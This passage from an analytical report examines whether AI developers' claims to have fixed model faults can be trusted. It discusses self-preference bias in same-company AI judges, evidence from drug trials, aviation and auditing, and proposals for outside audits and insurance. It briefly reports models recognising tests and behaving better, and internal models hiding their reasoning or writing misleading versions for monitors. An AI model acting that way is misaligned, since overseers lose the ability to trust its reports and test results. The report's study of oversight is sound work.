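In other cases one model grades another from the same company. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested whether such judges are lenient. Four models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, each answered 50 medical questions with the second half of the user's last message removed. A good answer would admit that information was missing. Each of the four models then graded all 200 answers, giving 800 verdicts.

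After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, judges still favoured answers from their own company's model (p = 0.04). Of the 24 possible pairings of judges and models, the real one showed the most favouritism. This gives a p-value of 1 in 24, the smallest this test can produce with only four models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the advantage was about ten percentage points, and leaving out the judge from its own company changed which model appeared safest.

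Afrasyab added this analysis after reviewers commented on the study. Many of the cuts fell in the middle of a word. In a sample of 50 answers, the AI judges approved 66% to 84%. Two independent clinicians, who didn't know which model had written each answer, approved 52% and 70%. The judges were clearly more lenient than the first clinician but not consistently more lenient than the second. Afrasyab, who works for the Swedish company Kinvectum, also served as a third human rater and disclosed this as a conflict of interest.

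*aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) used a larger sample of 3,000 messages from mental health, companionship and coaching conversations. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 1,000 each, and the same three models scored all the messages from 0 to 5. Google's Gemini scored its own messages 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, while GPT and Claude scored theirs about 0.12 points lower than the other judges did.

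Those figures do not adjust for how strictly each judge scores all messages, and the study's averages suggest a different picture after that adjustment. Gemini also scored its rivals' messages about 0.6 points higher than the other judges did, which leaves an advantage of roughly 0.4 for its own. Claude scored its rivals' messages about 0.9 points lower than the other judges did but its own only 0.1 lower, a relative advantage of about 0.8. GPT gave its own messages almost no relative advantage. With only three models, some of these differences may reflect taste in writing style rather than favouritism, and Gemini's scores were so close to the maximum that they had little room to rise. Even so, the data don't support concluding that Claude is free of bias towards its own messages.

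Keeman and Keeman also had their own judge model to promote, which they released as an alternative. Their human standard was a single psychologist from their lab who had helped design the test.

Anthropic has tested its own models for this bias. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of one of its system cards, two of its stronger models raised their scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written a transcript. An older model, Haiku 4.5, showed more favouritism. The test measured only the effect of the label. Removing the author's name would eliminate that effect, but a judge might still favour a familiar style.

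Same-family grading already matters in practice. After missing the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because a reviewer with a 50% chance of catching each such incident would still find all four one time in 16. Even AISI used an Anthropic model, Opus 5, to run the simulations in which it tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

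### The missing failure rate

No published study appears to have measured how often a model fix that its developer has certified turns out not to work. The three retested fixes are too few to estimate the rate. Even if they were a random sample, with Grok counted as a failure and the other two as successes, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

A proper estimate would need a list of the fixes that developers had declared successful, including the many that nobody has retested. Someone with no stake in the results would then have to test a random sample of them, using new tests that the models do not recognise as tests. Measuring developers' leniency would also require records of the fixes they tried and rejected, which they rarely publish.

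## Which findings carry over to AI developers

Nobody has measured how often AI developers certify model fixes that do not work, so outsiders judging such certificates have to use findings from other fields. A finding about drug trials or aircraft applies to AI developers only if the condition that caused the error there also exists at AI companies. The table shows whether it does for six sources of error. "Likely" means an error in the same direction probably occurs at AI companies, whatever its size.

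| Source of error | Condition that caused it elsewhere | Do AI developers meet it? | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests and results | Drug companies choose the comparison and can leave trials unpublished | Yes | Likely |
| Reading of vague results | Assessors know who had the new treatment, and the outcome takes judgement | Yes, unless they hide from graders which version wrote an answer | Likely |
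| Grading of severity | Managers must disclose a fault if they grade it as serious | Partly, since developers mostly write their own scales | Uncertain |
| Blindness to one's own repair | One mistaken idea shapes both the repair and its test | Yes, if the same team writes both | Likely |
| Pressure from the employer | People who want a release control the reviewer's pay and career | Yes, but nobody measured its effect on verdicts even at Boeing | Uncertain |
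| Payment by the client | The client chooses, pays and can drop the checker, and nobody repeats the check | Yes for auditors they hire, partly for other outsiders | Likely |

### Choosing, reading and grading

AI developers have at least as much freedom as drug companies to choose which tests to run and which results to report. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Testing a model is far cheaper than running a drug trial, which makes it easier to keep testing until something passes. If a faulty fix has a 30% chance of passing a noisy test, a team that runs five independent tests has an 83% chance of at least one pass.

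It helps if someone other than the developer keeps the tests. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) say that their company, Forum AI, publishes its grading standards but not its test questions, so that developers cannot tune their models to the questions. They are describing their own product, but the reasoning is sound.

The medical evidence on vague results carries over because many judgements about models are similarly vague. The reassuring evidence from cancer scans carries over less well, because the doctors worked with written criteria, a comparison group and often a second panel reading the same scans. A developer who reports how often a repaired model passes may have none of these.

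Blinding is much easier with text than with surgery. A developer can mix answers from the old and new versions of a model and give them to graders without labels. Written criteria help too. When Goldfarb's experts applied a written standard to decide whether AI answers about the news were neutral, their agreement reached 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But two graders who both want the model to pass can still agree on the wrong answer.

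The case that developers grade the severity of their own incidents leniently is weaker. The evidence from other fields is limited, and in the one AI incident that both a developer and a government institute graded, the developer was no more lenient than the institute. Developers do sometimes have a similar incentive, however. Williams and Scurrell (2026) point out in *The Watchtower Imperative* that laws such as the EU's AI Act require developers to report incidents only above a high threshold. A developer gains by grading an incident just below that threshold, much as a manager gains by calling a material weakness a lesser fault.

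### Repairing, answering to a boss and hiring a checker

Software engineers can usually trace a fault to particular lines of code, but developers retraining a model often cannot. They instead train it on examples of the bad behaviour and then test it on similar ones. For example, users might find that a model gives dangerous instructions when asked for them as part of a story. The developers train it to refuse such stories, and it passes a test on new ones. If the real fault is that the model complies with any request made in small steps, the test will miss it.

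Williams and Scurrell describe a related problem they call the familiarity blind spot. In-house testers are mostly adult technical professionals, so they look for failures they can imagine. A security researcher may recognise manipulation in a prompt that a child would take for ordinary conversation. Williams and Scurrell did not measure this effect, but their argument suggests that outside testers with the same background as the developer's staff would miss many of the same failures.

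Employees at AI companies probably face pressure from their employers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from more than two dozen sources that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. Staff with direct knowledge of the issue fear that executives will put profit before safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it may hold back releases even if doing so hurts its own interests.

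A disagreement like this gives the maker an opportunity to pressure reviewers, but it also shows that people can judge a product harshly while its maker pays them. Mills does not report how many reviewers changed a verdict. Boeing's staff survey also lacks a comparable figure, so the effect of pressure on certificates is uncertain in both industries.

AI developers are about to become ordinary audit clients. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up part of the accord as "police yourselves". The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire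 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

Many current outside testers are governments or non-profits that don't charge the developer. But Brundage and colleagues observe that these testers depend on the companies' goodwill for access, and sometimes for funding. A developer that can refuse access next time has much the same power over a tester as a client has over an auditor it can drop.

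The small size of the market could either increase or reduce the pressure on AI auditors to be lenient. An AI auditor with six possible clients would suffer badly from losing one, whereas a pollution auditor in Gujarat had hundreds of factories to choose from. But a developer that dislikes a strict auditor will find few lenient ones to replace it.

### What makes AI easier to check

A tester can run the same test on a model thousands of times, which nobody can do with a drug trial or an aircraft. If a repaired model still misbehaves once in every 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of exposing the problem. Another tester can then repeat the tests to check whether the developer reported the result correctly.

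Repeating tests has limits, though. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI companies, explains in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that a tester needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and often cannot get them all. Small changes in a prompt can alter the result, and repeating a full set of tests takes substantial time and computing power. Running one prompt 3,000 times also reveals little about how the model responds to prompts that nobody has tried.

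Outsiders can often test a released model without the developer's permission, whereas an investor cannot test a company's payment controls. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot to do what its developer says it no longer does, as Reuters reporters did with Grok. Outsiders cannot run this check if the developer keeps the model in-house. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to reserve their strongest future models for internal use.

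A failed fix may also become public quickly because so many people use the product. Failed security fixes in Linux mostly went unnoticed for months, and errors in company accounts can go unnoticed for years. A team that expects users to expose a bad fix within a week has a strong incentive to check it properly. The incentive is weaker for a fault that appears once in a million conversations, or only during long tasks that nobody is watching.

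### What makes AI harder to check

Managers and auditors can argue about whether a weakness is material because they share a definition, but AI has no equivalent. Frontier Model Forum says that without technical standards, assessors design their tests differently, which makes results hard to compare. Under the White House timetable that Stan describes, the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place for their safety controls, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The first auditors may therefore have to check a company against standards that it is still writing.

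Developers also change their models faster than anyone can audit them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that its conclusions expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. They report that companies often update their systems without letting outside assessors reassess the risk.

A model's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and the conversation so far. A fix that works in a chat window may fail when the same model controls a computer for six hours. An honest team can therefore get a passing result that holds only in its own test environment. Results that vary between settings also make biased judgement easier, because a tester who wants the model to pass can dismiss the failures as unrealistic.

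Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Independent testing does not solve this problem, because a model can mislead outsiders too, but a tester who hopes for a clean result has less reason to question whether it is genuine.

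The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can conduct rigorous and secure assessments. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) add that assessors may recruit people from AI companies who still own shares they cannot yet sell. An outside assessor can therefore have a direct financial stake in the developer.

How easily outsiders can check a developer's claim to have fixed a model depends on the fault. If ordinary users can trigger and recognise the behaviour, the fix may be easier to check than a company's accounts. If the behaviour is rare, or the model is used only inside the company, outsiders have little evidence beyond the developer's word.

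### The case for outside audits

Brundage and colleagues support outside audits mainly because developers cannot foresee every risk in their own systems and have commercial reasons to release those systems. They want private firms to do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts. Governments would set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones.

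Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, and say the top two are not yet feasible. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

Their evidence from other industries consists largely of well-known failures, which cannot show how often self-certification fails. Two of these, the accounting scandals at Enron and the German payments company Wirecard, happened even though both companies had outside auditors. They are evidence against a poor form of outside audit, but they provide little evidence about whether companies would do worse with no outside audit.

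More direct evidence comes from government testers in Britain and the United States, who found problems in models before release that the developers then dealt with. Outsiders can evidently find faults that developers have missed. It is unknown whether they find more than additional in-house testers would in the same time.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessment complements internal work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. Engineering research gives this some support, since programmers who did not know the code were worse at repairing it and at reviewing repairs. But the Forum's report mainly describes what its member companies do or have considered. It does not make comparisons with other industries or include data on how many faults internal and external teams find.

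Brundage and colleagues also say that audits complement internal safety work, so the two sides disagree more about who controls the audit. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes, based on what they expect to be most informative. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and change the scope when they find something unexpected. The drug trials are a reason to prefer giving auditors this control, because much of the bias there came from choices companies made before anyone read the results.

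### Precedents that prove less than they seem to

A rule requiring outside oversight can show that a society chose it, but not that it works. Several works nonetheless treat the lesson of older industries as settled. Williams and Scurrell, for example, argue that aviation, pharmaceuticals and financial auditing demonstrate why outside oversight of AI must be mandatory. They cite international aviation rules, a European guideline on monitoring drugs, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and a book about auditing.

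Williams and Scurrell also write that aviation rejects self-attestation by manufacturers, but in the United States more than 1,000 Boeing employees make findings on the regulator's behalf. They warn that audits can decay into ritual, and they leave it to future research to measure the difference in detection rates between internal and partly external testing, which the precedents would need to establish.

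Other authors use the analogy more briefly. Goldfarb and colleagues write that companies cannot audit their own accounts or approve their own drugs, but cite no evidence about what happens when companies try. In an August 2026 opinion article in Fortune, Freedman and Hadfield make the same comparison with Boeing, drug approval and company audits. They claim that every other high-stakes industry already relies on the kind of independent institutions they propose for AI.

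A regulator decides whether to approve a drug, but it usually relies on trials run by the company seeking approval. An AI regulator that made the final decision but left testing to developers would copy the feature of drug approval that seems to have allowed the most bias.

Bommasani and colleagues are more careful. They argue for "trust but verify" using case studies of consumer products and energy, as well as research on AI. Case studies can show that verification is feasible and what happened without it. That is enough to justify trying verification, but not to predict how much it will help.

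### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* accepts that private bodies could help govern AI but objects to letting developers select and pay them. Evidence from other fields supports this objection better than it supports the general case for audits, because the Gujarat experiment and the change in Standard & Poor's fees both provide evidence on the effect of changing who pays.

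The Institute would instead make developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money when they judge a developer's safety. In another article, the Institute for Law and AI explains that an insurer profits from any reduction in risk after it sells a policy, which is why car insurers offer safety training and monitor driving. An insurer that accepts a false claim about a fix may have to pay for the resulting harm.

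The plan's weakness is that insurers may not be able to tell a good fix from a bad one. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers could not reliably verify their customers' precautions. Compulsory insurance might give insurers the power to demand access. But an insurer can lose no more than its capital, so it has little reason to care whether a catastrophe would cost ten or a hundred times that amount.

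Koivula and Tlaie propose a shared fund that would select and pay assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron and research that they say shows financial dependence systematically biases auditors. Research on company auditors is more divided than they suggest. The Gujarat reform, which also used a central fund, is better evidence for their plan, although it added random assignment and repeat measurements.

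Supporters of outside audits have interests too. The funders of Brundage's non-profit institute include the AI Underwriting Company and Fathom, a group that drafts model laws for private verifiers, according to a January report in Fortune (2026). Hadfield developed the theory behind such verifiers. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but a reader who discounts the Forum's view because AI companies fund the Forum should discount these supporters' views too.

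### Three ways to certify a fix

When the team that made a fix also certifies it, the main risk is that its test will rest on the same mistake as the fix. The most relevant evidence comes from the failed Linux fixes and the teaching programmes whose developers wrote their own tests, though neither shows how many extra faults self-certification lets through. But the team knows more about the fix than anyone else, and its own certification may be enough for a minor fault that users would quickly notice.

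A separate team in the same company can avoid the original mistake if it writes its own tests before hearing the fixers' explanation. It can also see training records and unreleased versions that outsiders rarely get. There is little evidence on how much this helps. Studies of separate software teams had conflicting results, second checks by nurses caught few additional errors, and Boeing's reviewers still faced pressure through their pay after the company moved them into a separate structure. None of this research measured how much less often a separate team approves a faulty repair than the fixers do.

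Stan reports that under the White House accord, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and should aim for an independent board committee to meet by the end of January to review compliance. A team that could take its findings to that committee would be better protected than one that reports to the manager in charge of the launch. The published commitments do not settle who will control the team's pay.

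The most relevant evidence on outside auditors depends on who appoints them. If developers hire their own auditors, the best guide is Gujarat's ordinary system, where auditors cleared most violations. The reformed system, where false reports fell sharply, is the best guide if a fund or regulator assigns the auditors and someone repeats part of their work. Auditing AI would still require far more knowledge and access than measuring chimney dust.

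The rules under discussion in the United States include several of these options. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals, none of them yet law. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. Under the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July, developers would have hired these organisations themselves, according to the Institute for Law and AI. Connecticut has already passed a law for a pilot with up to five such organisations.

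Government evaluators would not depend on developers for fees, but they could still miss important changes, as the FAA did with MCAS. Evaluators inside an AI company would be closer to the work than the FAA was, provided the company told them about every change.

### Why no other field can supply a discount rate

Most of the available numbers from these fields measure the wrong thing, so they don't provide a standard amount by which to mark down every developer's claim. For example, nobody can convert the sponsorship effect in drug trials, or the ratio for unblinded assessors, into the chance that a certified fix is faulty.

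Even the figures for false clearances differ widely. Managers without an auditor seemed to clear faulty financial controls about 1.7 times as often as managers with one. Gujarat's auditors cleared violations about 4.6 times as often in the ordinary system as in the reformed one. If a disinterested checker would clear 10% of faulty fixes, the first ratio would suggest that a developer checking its own fixes would clear 17% of the faulty ones, and the second would suggest 46%.

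If 5% of fixes are faulty and every sound one passes, 0.9% of certificates would be bad using the first figure and 2.4% using the second. If half of all fixes are faulty, those shares would be 14.5% and 31.5%. So with the borrowed figures, the share of bad certificates could be anywhere from about one in 100 to almost one in three, depending on how many fixes are faulty, which nobody knows.

A better failure rate would not be enough either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that nuclear and aerospace engineers can estimate risks because they can list most of the ways a system might fail. No such list exists for general-purpose AI models, because they operate in open-ended settings. A certificate can be wrong because of a failure that neither the developer nor a disinterested checker thought to test, and discounting the certificate for the developer's self-interest does not account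 for such failures.

As with drug companies, discounting every developer's claims by the same amount would be unfair to a developer that tests strictly and too generous to one that hides bad results. Developers might also overstate their claims to offset the discount, as the advisers in the coin jar experiment may have done. A developer that expects outsiders to mark down its claims by a fifth has a reason to overstate them by a quarter, which would cancel the discount.
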